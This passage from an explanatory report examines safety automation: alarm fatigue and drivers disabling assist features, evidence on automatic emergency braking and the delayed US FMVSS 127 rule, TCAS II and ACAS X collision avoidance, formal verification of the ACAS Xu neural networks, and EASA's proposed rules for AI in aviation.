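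*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 real-world conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. Professional controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late. They often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they already knew about the problem.

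This is good evidence that frequent false alarms need not make people ignore real ones, because it comes from professionals at work. It is weaker evidence that false alarms are harmless, because five facilities are few for detecting a trend and the 47 percent rate is far below the 99 percent in West Africa. The finding also may not apply to a truck driver who cannot see behind the shelving and has only the warning to rely on.

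*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* recounts a rule of thumb, used by some researchers, that an aid less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable can be worse than no aid. That figure does not apply directly to the share of alarms that are real. The blade camera is right during thousands of uneventful hours, so its overall accuracy could be above 99 percent even if two out of three of its stops are false.

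In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In industry, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses of AI from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. Respondents named alert fatigue, over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks, but the survey did not measure how often any of them occurred.

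### Switching it off

Cars provide unusually direct evidence on bypassing because researchers can check the settings instead of asking drivers. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) examined 2,384 cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. Lane-departure systems were on in 87 percent of them, compared with 51 percent in a similar study in 2016. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reports that an older study of Hondas found lane warnings on in only a third of cars.

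Design probably explains much of the increase. Newer systems more often steer the car back into its lane instead of just warning the driver, and drivers are more likely to leave steering systems on. They are also more likely to leave a system on when they have to turn it off through a settings menu instead of with a button. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying lane alerts. But the two studies covered different mixes of manufacturers, and in 2023 the share of cars with the system turned on ranged from 56 to 99 percent by manufacturer.

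Far fewer audible speed warnings were switched on, only 14 percent. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of such warnings would reduce fatal crashes by about 5 percent. If the benefit rises in proportion to use, 14 percent use would reduce them by only about 0.7 percent. Even that may be too high, because drivers who habitually speed have the most reason to turn the sound off.

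Surveys in Australia had similar results. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five drivers whose cars have driver-assistance features has switched at least one of them off. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows* describes an insurer's survey in which 69 percent of those who had switched something off called the systems annoying or distracting.

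An off switch raises b and can lower g, so removing it makes sense only where false interventions are rare or mild enough for people to cope with them. The Lion Air crew who landed safely did so by switching the automation off. Many carmakers have nearly removed the off switch for emergency braking, which drivers of most newer cars either cannot disable or have to disable again on every trip.

### Losing the skill to do without it

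People who rely on a safety function may lose the habits or skills that protected them before, which raises h in the formula. Suppose the workers at the blade become less careful and h doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. With the camera always on, expected injuries rise only from 0.012 to 0.022 a year. But if the plant later removed the camera, it could expect 2 injuries a year, twice as many as before it had one.

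The clearest figure in these sources comes from a Wharton business school study of students, cited in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*. Students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but 17 percent worse in exams without it, compared with peers who had never used it. Those students were still learning, whereas an experienced pilot or crane driver already has the skills for the job and might lose them slowly, or not at all.

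The delays in the air traffic experiment probably came from inattention rather than lost skill. The students had recently learned to resolve conflicts by hand and used the automation for only 90 minutes, which is too little time to forget much. Employers can use refresher training to restore a lost skill, but it may do little for someone who has stopped paying attention.

To find out whether a warning camera has made its drivers less skilled or too reliant on it, a warehouse could test them without a working camera before it introduces the system and again a year later, and compare them with drivers who never had one. Drivers who have become worse even when they know the camera is off have lost some skill, while those who do worse only when it fails without their knowledge have been relying on it too much.

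## Automatic emergency braking in road vehicles

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. About 90 percent of new cars in the United States have some form of it, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Cars with and without AEB have shared the roads for years, so researchers can count real crashes instead of assuming error rates, as was done for the blade camera.

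### From the sensors to the brakes

A typical system has a radar at the front of the car and a camera behind the windscreen. The radar sends out radio waves and accurately measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects them, even in the dark. However, it gives only a coarse picture, in which a steel plate on the road can resemble a stationary car. The camera gives a detailed picture but is worse at judging distance.

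A learned component then detects vehicles and people in each camera image and scores each detection. Tracking software links the detections from one image to the next, matches them with the radar's measurements, and estimates where each object is heading. It also filters out brief errors, such as a shadow that resembles a pedestrian in a single image, but this takes time. If the software waits 0.2 seconds for more images, a car at 80 km/h travels another 4.4 metres.

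For each object in the car's path, the software calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 80 km/h is 40 metres behind one travelling at 20 km/h, the closing speed is 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.4 seconds. As this time falls, the system first warns the driver, then brakes gently, then brakes fully. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds the extra braking force needed.

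Object detection is usually the learned part, while programmers write the rules for tracking objects, calculating time to collision and braking. Some manufacturers may also use learned components elsewhere, for example to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A system that uses only radar may need no machine learning. Engineers can check the written rules by hand, but the car may still not brake for a pedestrian if the learned component fails to detect them.

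### Eighty kilometres an hour towards a stationary car

Suppose a driver is looking at a phone as the car approaches a stationary one at 80 km/h (50 mph) on a dry road. The US safety standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes a similar test, which begins 5 seconds before the cars would collide, when they are 111 metres apart.

The thresholds in this example are invented. Gentle braking slows the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second, and full braking slows it by 9.

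| Event | Gap | Time to collision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test begins | 111 m | 5.0 s | 80 km/h |
| Warning | 56 m | 2.5 s | 80 km/h |
| Gentle braking begins | 40 m | 1.8 s | 80 km/h |
| Full braking begins, half a second later | 29 m | 1.5 s | 73 km/h |
| Car stops | 7 m | – | 0 |

Late detection quickly uses up the 7 metres to spare. If the software recognised the stationary car only at 20 metres and braked fully at once, the cars would collide at about 42 km/h. On a wet road, where full braking might slow the car by only 5 metres per second each second, the car in the table would hit the stationary one at about 39 km/h even with perfect detection.

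Avoiding a collision is harder still at high speeds, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 80 km/h, full braking has to begin at least 1.2 seconds before the collision would occur. At 145 km/h (90 mph), it has to begin at least 2.2 seconds before, when the obstacle is 90 metres away and an attentive driver might still be planning to change lanes. The software therefore has to either brake at that point, at the risk of interrupting a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle, or wait until braking can only reduce the speed of the collision.

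### What happened in 21 million crashes

The most extensive evidence comes from *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). In PARTS, carmakers work with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). MITRE, a non-profit research company, runs PARTS and carried out the study.

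Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles of 168 models. MITRE compared these by vehicle identification number with police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023. This produced 7.7 million matches, of which 2.1 million were relevant to the features in the study.

The researchers compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. A car's own AEB should reduce the first kind of crash but not the second, so the second kind indicates how much the cars were exposed to traffic. The researchers needed this measure because they did not know how far each car had travelled and so could not calculate crashes per mile.

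| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58 percent lower for cars with AEB. But these cars also tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. After adjustment for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, the estimated effect of AEB is a 49 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 50 percent). The estimated reduction grew from 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 percent for 2021–2023.

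Neither figure measures the contribution of machine learning. PARTS recorded whether the manufacturer had fitted AEB but did not compare the software. The improvement over the years could come from better-trained models, better radar, thresholds that trigger earlier or stronger brakes. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so drivers who braked when they heard it may have prevented some of the crashes.

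The narrow confidence interval covers only random error. Almost all new cars had AEB by 2020, which left few without it for comparison, so the researchers assumed that the 2015 to 2019 trend among cars without AEB had continued. If it did not, the results for the newest cars are wrong. The researchers also had no data on whether drivers had switched AEB off. If many had, AEB prevents more crashes when switched on than the study found.

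Carmakers had an interest in a good result, and employees of Toyota and NHTSA chaired the study. MITRE's role as an independent operator reduces the concern about bias, and PARTS notes that earlier studies of AEB had similar results.

AEB was less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and on roads with low speed limits. It also prevented a smaller share of crashes into motorcycles, buses and large trucks than into cars. Its effect fell by about 4 percent for every 1,000 pounds of extra vehicle weight, and PARTS found no statistically significant effect for the heaviest pickups. AEB is therefore less effective in some situations where a crash is especially dangerous, such as when a heavy pickup approaches a motorcycle.

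PARTS counted crashes without measuring how severe they were. If AEB reduces an impact from 80 to 42 km/h, the study counts the crash as one AEB failed to prevent, although the slower impact has about a quarter of the energy. Conversely, halving front-to-rear crashes does not halve road deaths, because many people die in other kinds of crash.

### Why pedestrians benefit less

PARTS found that AEB with pedestrian detection cut crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 percent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. The reduction was about 26 percent in the raw counts, before adjustment for other differences between the cars. This result depends far more on those adjustments than the result for front-to-rear crashes does.

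Timing probably explains part of the gap between 49 and 9 percent. The car ahead is usually in view throughout the approach, whereas a pedestrian may appear suddenly from the side. In one test in the US standard, a child-sized dummy walks out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. If the parked cars are as close to the moving car's path as the test allows, the dummy takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the middle of that path. A car at 50 km/h needs the last 0.8 seconds for full braking, so the system has only about 0.8 seconds to detect the dummy, predict that it will cross, and build up brake pressure.

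Pedestrians also vary more in appearance than the backs of cars. They crouch, push prams or carry large objects, and at night they may wear dark clothes. The learned component has to recognise all of them, but a low threshold would make the car brake for people only standing at the kerb. PARTS could not show that darkness made pedestrian detection less effective, but its sample contained only about 17,000 crashes with people outside vehicles, too few to compare many conditions reliably.

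The 9 percent also depends on which crashes were counted. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect. It left out crashes with no reported injuries. A pedestrian hit at 20 km/h instead of 50 is still likely to be counted as injured, although the lower speed may have saved their life. The 9 percent could therefore understate the benefit considerably. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) announced further work on severity. Severity matters especially for pedestrians, who account for 18 percent of US traffic deaths.

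### Features that steer for comfort

AEB intervenes only when a crash is close, whereas lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, which controls the speed and the distance to the car ahead, provides partial automation. Carmakers sell this mainly as a convenience that makes long drives less tiring, and the driver still has to watch the road.

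PARTS compared three sets of lane features by their effect on crashes in which a single vehicle left the road:

| Features on the car | Estimated cut in crashes | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 2 percent | −1 to 5 percent |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5 percent | 3 to 8 percent |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4 percent | 1 to 8 percent |

Lane keeping steers briefly when the car drifts out of its lane. Adding lane centring did not produce a larger cut in crashes, so these figures are no evidence that it prevents additional ones. In the raw counts, cars with all three features had about 40 percent fewer crashes, but almost all of that difference disappeared after adjustment, so an advertisement that accurately quoted the raw counts could still mislead buyers.

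The comparison is a weak test of partial automation because PARTS did not know whether lane centring was switched on before a crash, and not every car in that group combined it with automatic speed control. Drivers may have used it for only a small part of their journeys. The system was least effective where the speed limit was 65 mph or more, which surprised the researchers because such roads often have clear lane markings.

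One possible explanation is that drivers pay less attention when the car steers for them, as some did in the IIHS studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers. AEB is less likely to have this effect because drivers must still steer and brake in ordinary traffic, although they could rely on the system too much.

Regulators have also examined partial automation after individual crashes. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) links to a report on a US investigation of hands-free driving technology in Ford's Mustang Mach-E following fatal crashes. An investigation can reveal how such a system fails, but not whether people crash more often with it than without it. To find that out, researchers would need to know how far people drive with the system on and compare the crash rate with that of manual driving on similar roads.

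### Braking for nothing

AEB can also brake when there is no danger, which drivers often call phantom braking. On a motorway, this may cause a rear-end collision. If a car brakes to a stop from 100 km/h and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the cars will collide even if the second driver then brakes equally hard.

A car meets far more harmless objects than real emergencies, so an error rate that seems tiny for each object can be too high for a car. In an invented example, suppose a car passes 100 signs, parked cars and bridges a day, and its AEB system wrongly brakes for one in 100,000. It will brake needlessly about once every 2.7 years. If the driver needs AEB once in ten years, there will be between three and four false interventions for each real one.

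Perez also links to reports that hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners had complained of their cars braking for no reason, and that a judge had let a class action over Nissan's system proceed. In February 2022, NHTSA opened investigations into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y and in Honda's Accord and CR-V. The Tesla complaints involved drivers using driver-assistance features, so not all phantom braking comes from AEB.

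Complaints are a poor guide to how often false braking happens. Many drivers never report a brief jolt, while news coverage can prompt others to report one from months before. Some may also mistake justified braking for false braking because they did not see the danger.

Recalls give firmer evidence of a defect. In autumn 2021, Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars after a software update that could trigger false collision warnings and unexpected braking. One update can introduce a systematic failure like this in thousands of cars overnight, but Tesla could also fix this one with another update, without replacing any parts.

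The PARTS comparison is badly suited to detecting harm from false braking. If a car brakes for nothing and is hit from behind, the crash counts towards the group that AEB is supposed not to affect, which makes AEB appear more effective. For example, if AEB made cars 10 percent more likely to be hit from behind, the true cut in crashes into the vehicle ahead would be about 44 percent instead of 49. The study provides no evidence of an effect this large, but the net-risk formula for an added safety function requires a separate count of false interventions, which the study does not provide.

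### The US rule and its delay

Most new cars already had AEB when NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. In 2016, 20 carmakers had promised to fit it to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target. The promise set a low standard for performance, which many current systems far exceed. Under one of its two options, a car qualified if it slowed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, so it could approach a stationary target at 25 mph and still hit it at 15 mph.

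The new standard requires cars to avoid contact altogether in its tests. News coverage often mentions 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, but these are the speeds up to which AEB has to work. The track tests are slower:

| Situation | AEB has to work up to | Fastest track test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | 90 mph | 50 mph |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes too gently | 90 mph | 62 mph |
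| Adult crossing the road | 45 mph | 37 mph |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 45 mph | 31 mph |
| Adult walking along the road | 45 mph | 40 mph |

In the 62 mph test, a machine presses the brake one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car by about 4 metres per second every second. At that rate, the car would need almost 100 metres to stop without additional braking from AEB.

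Some pedestrian tests take place in darkness, but all tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight. Every test requires a dry, nearly level road and no rain or fog. These conditions make the results repeatable but exclude wet roads, where PARTS found AEB less effective.

Two tests check for false braking at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. In both, the system must not brake noticeably harder than the driver. Passing shows that the system can handle two known causes of false braking, but a car that brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles could easily pass both tests.

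The standard also forbids an off switch for drivers, except in police vehicles. AEB may switch off in certain modes, such as towing.

*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (an industry group) and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA made small changes in November 2024. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the decision "disastrous" and predicted that it would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety. The Alliance went to court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

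On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would still get an extra year. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. The proposal also clarifies the permitted variation in test speeds and adds procedures for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

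Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and of consumer, health and safety groups, called the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply and most new cars already have some form of AEB. The alliance also found it odd that the government was delaying automatic braking while speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on it.

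A system that only slows the car is much easier to build than one that avoids contact at 50 mph, so the wide use of AEB doesn't establish whether carmakers can meet the standard. NHTSA's test results are better evidence, but they come from cars built about four years before the original deadline. They don't show what carmakers could achieve by 2029 if the deadline stayed in place.

The delay could also lead to more deaths. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year, according to Harris and colleagues. If this is the annual benefit once every car on the road complies, each year's new cars would prevent about 360 deaths over their time on the road. Letting two years of new cars miss the standard would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths, spread over many years. The number would be smaller if carmakers improved their systems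 anyway. Keeping the 2029 deadline would also save fewer lives if carmakers rushed to finish their systems and false braking caused deaths. NHTSA is asking for data on that risk before it makes a final decision.

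## Collision avoidance in aircraft

On airliners, the last protection against a midair collision gives instructions that the pilots have to carry out, whereas automatic emergency braking in a car applies the brakes itself. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a computer calculates in advance the best instruction for each of millions of situations.

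### The rules of TCAS II

The US Congress required TCAS after midair collisions over San Diego in 1978, which killed 144 people, and Cerritos in 1986, which killed 82. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) recounts this history. The article is by researchers at Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop both TCAS and the next-generation system.

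TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and altitude. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If another aircraft might become a threat, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic". If they need to act, they receive a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb". TCAS never tells them to turn. It selects an advisory in three steps:

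1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. It issues an advisory only if both numbers are small.
2. It calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilots respond after 5 seconds, and selects the direction that gives more separation.
3. It selects the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation.

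When both aircraft have TCAS, their units exchange messages so that the aircraft do not both climb or both descend. Many other rules deal with sensor errors and pilots who respond differently than expected.

The rules in TCAS did not cover every case. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. One crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

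TCAS also produces many false interventions. In over four years of US records, 51 percent of resolution advisories came when aircraft were following a normal procedure, flying 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions.

### Decisions under uncertainty

The designers of ACAS X describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions whose results are partly random. It has four parts:

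- **States** describe the situation, here the positions and velocities of both aircraft. ACAS X may need as many as 10 million.
- **Actions** are the available choices, here the possible advisories and "no alert".
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past.
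- **Costs** express what the designers want to avoid. A near collision has a large cost and an advisory a small one, and reversing or strengthening an advisory costs extra.

The best action is the one with the lowest expected total cost. Let Jₜ(s) be that cost in state s with t steps left until the aircraft pass each other, c(a) the cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) the chance that the action leads to state s′. Then:

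**Jₜ(s) = minₐ { c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Jₜ₋₁(s′) }**

The sum covers all possible next states. When no steps are left, the cost is that of a collision if the aircraft have collided and zero otherwise. The computer starts with these final costs and works backwards one step at a time, a method called dynamic programming. At each step it reuses the costs it has just calculated, so it does not have to list every possible flight path, of which there are more than there are particles in the universe. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

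### Climb now or wait

An example with invented numbers shows how the method chooses between "climb" and "no alert". In this example, the aircraft collide if they are at the same height when they pass. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and each climb advisory carries a penalty of 15. Real designers would set the collision penalty far higher.

Heights come in blocks. After a climb advisory, the aircraft rises one block with probability 0.9 and stays level with probability 0.1, perhaps because the pilot reacts late. Without an advisory, it stays level with probability 0.6 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.2 each. With one step left, the expected costs are:

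| Height above the other aircraft | Climb | No alert | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same height | 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 25 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 25 |
| One block | 15 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 15 |
| Two blocks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the aircraft is one block above with two steps left. The costs in the last column become the costs of the next states:

- **Climb:** 15 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 = 16.5
- **No alert:** 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.2 × 0 = 14

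Waiting is better because the aircraft may drift clear, and the system can still issue an advisory one step later. If the penalty for an advisory were only 5, the same calculation would give 5.5 for climbing and 6 for waiting, so the system would issue one immediately.

Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of ACAS X. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait and see which ends up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay.

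The results go into a lookup table, which was about 300 megabytes in the 2012 version. Once a second, the onboard equipment uses its sensor readings to estimate how likely each possible state is, then uses these probabilities to look up the best advisory. Engineers can change the system's behaviour by loading a new table, without changing the code.

### Optimisation without training

A computer produces the ACAS X table by optimising over a model. Designers specify probabilities and penalties, and the computer finds the best actions for them. Engineers use radar records to make their models of aircraft and pilots realistic, but nobody trains the table on examples, so it is not a learned component. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, nevertheless describes the system as using machine learning.

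The table can therefore be wrong even if the computer makes no mistake. In the simplified version, pilots always take 5 seconds to respond, so alerting in the last 5 seconds is never the best action. A pilot who could react in 3 seconds would then get no advisory, even though one might prevent the collision. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots do not respond as assumed. The ACAS X model therefore includes a wide range of response times, each with a probability.

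Whoever sets the penalty for issuing an advisory is also making a judgement about safety, because they are deciding how many unnecessary advisories pilots should accept to avoid one more collision.

### Simulations against TCAS II

Kochenderfer and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same simulated encounters. ACAS X issued 40 percent fewer alerts overall, but the difference varied widely:

| Normal procedure | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
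|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Alerts increased on parallel approaches because the model did not include these approaches. The increase could reduce protection, since some operators already switch off TCAS resolution advisories on parallel approaches to avoid frequent alerts.

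The safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 100 near midair collisions without either system, there would be about 9 with TCAS and 5 with ACAS X, including any that the system itself causes.

The article gives the reduction in risk from TCAS to ACAS X as 47 percent. It also reports a 54 percent improvement in safety, but this seems to be a misreading, since 54 percent is the share of the TCAS risk that remains with ACAS X.

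These are good results for a prototype, but they come from its developers, who adjusted the design over six rounds of tests on the models and data sets used for evaluation, so the results could be worse on new encounters. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) adds that existing analyses of both systems severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre. The safety guarantees from those analyses may not hold if a real pilot manoeuvres in a way they excluded.

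### Slow adoption

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, has been slow to enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a standard for it in February 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. But by September 2023 nobody had applied for certification under the new standard, according to an FAA presentation, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). European rules still required TCAS II and did not yet allow ACAS Xa, although Europe's air traffic research programme had found the system mature enough for a decision on industrial production (SESAR Joint Undertaking, *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note*).

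The FAA regards TCAS as a supplement to pilots, who remain responsible for avoiding collisions, but still treats its failures as serious. For ACAS Xa, it classes a missing or incorrect advisory as "hazardous", one grade below "catastrophic", and a false advisory as "major". Air traffic control and the pilots' lookout can justify a higher failure rate than the FAA normally accepts at this grade.

The FAA also wants crews to know promptly when the system has stopped working. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided over Brazil without either crew receiving an advisory, after the Embraer's pilots failed to notice that their transponder and TCAS were not operating.

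The family also includes ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu for small ones and ACAS Xr for helicopters. US lawmakers took up ACAS Xr after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. A bill before the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would require it on certain helicopters and similar aircraft in the airspace around the busiest airports. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* describes a provision for the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could issue advisories at lower altitudes than it does now.

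### A table compressed into neural networks

ACAS Xu, which can give turn instructions to unmanned aircraft, uses a table that scores five options for each situation: a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, a strong right turn, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might not fit in certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores.

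In the prototype, 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes replaced the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

These networks are learned components, but their developers have an advantage over those of a camera that detects hands, because the table provides a reference answer for every situation it contains. But the networks also produce scores for situations between the table's entries, where there is no reference answer to check them against. Earlier certification work on ACAS X used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover every possible distance, angle and speed.

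### What Reluplex proved in 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used mathematical proof to check collision-avoidance networks over whole ranges of inputs at once. Each network has 300 units in six layers. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. The network would be linear, and easy to analyse, if it were known which units pass on zero. But with 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and non-zero units, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

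Reluplex assumes that a property is false and searches for a counterexample, such as a situation in which another aircraft is directly ahead and the network's advice is "clear of conflict". If it finds one, the property is false, but if it can rule out every possibility, the property is proved for the whole range of inputs.

It avoids checking most of the combinations by calculating the limits of each unit's sum. If a sum cannot be negative in the situations under study, that unit needs no further checking. The researchers often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units into separate cases settled all the others.

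They tested ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar situations | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
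| The advice is consistent within a particular range of situations (six properties) | 1 each | Proved for 4, false for 1, no answer in time for 1 |

The 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The other false property revealed a real error. A network could give advice that differed from the table's when the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

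Some proofs were slow, and one property took about 50 hours on a single network. Katz and colleagues proved for small networks that small input changes never have a large effect anywhere in the input space. They could not prove this for the full-size networks, but they did prove it around individual points on one of the 45. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results were not strictly guaranteed.

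The properties concern only the advice. They do not establish that two aircraft will miss each other if one follows the advice, because that also depends on how both aircraft move.

### Network verification in 2026

Software can now solve the same problems in minutes. In the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, entrants had to settle 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, based on the same ten properties. Three tools answered all of them within the 116-second limit per question, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Two researchers built one of these tools, which came second overall, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

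Larger networks are harder to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. For image-recognition networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 verification questions. It settled 38 of 60 on a set that included deliberately difficult questions. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

Proofs about image networks are also narrower. They typically establish only that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture would not change the network's answer. For the camera above the blade, such a proof might show that slightly different lighting would not make the network miss the hand in one photograph, but not that it would detect a hand in a dark glove. By contrast, each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, all with a physical meaning, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation exactly.

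Verification tools can also contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

### European rules for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), they set general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to AI that assists people or works with them. EASA wrote the rules in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

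A second proposal will apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA says it may have to amend regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management, aerodromes and the airspace for drones. Separate requirements make sense because people can correct errors more easily in some areas than in others. A maintenance engineer might have hours to check an AI's suggestion, while a pilot has seconds to respond to a collision warning.

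In a 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA argues that the amount of assurance work should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the AI. For example, a tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently check its results. If they rely on the results for safety without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

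In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper on AI beyond systems that work alongside people to advanced automation, where the person in charge may be far away or absent. An unmanned aircraft that followed a neural network's turn advice without human supervision would probably belong in this category. The paper now also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

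None of the proposed rules was final in September 2026. The public comment period on the general requirements had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses. It had planned to issue the second proposal during 2026, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace.

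## Detecting people, obstacles and defects on railways and in industry

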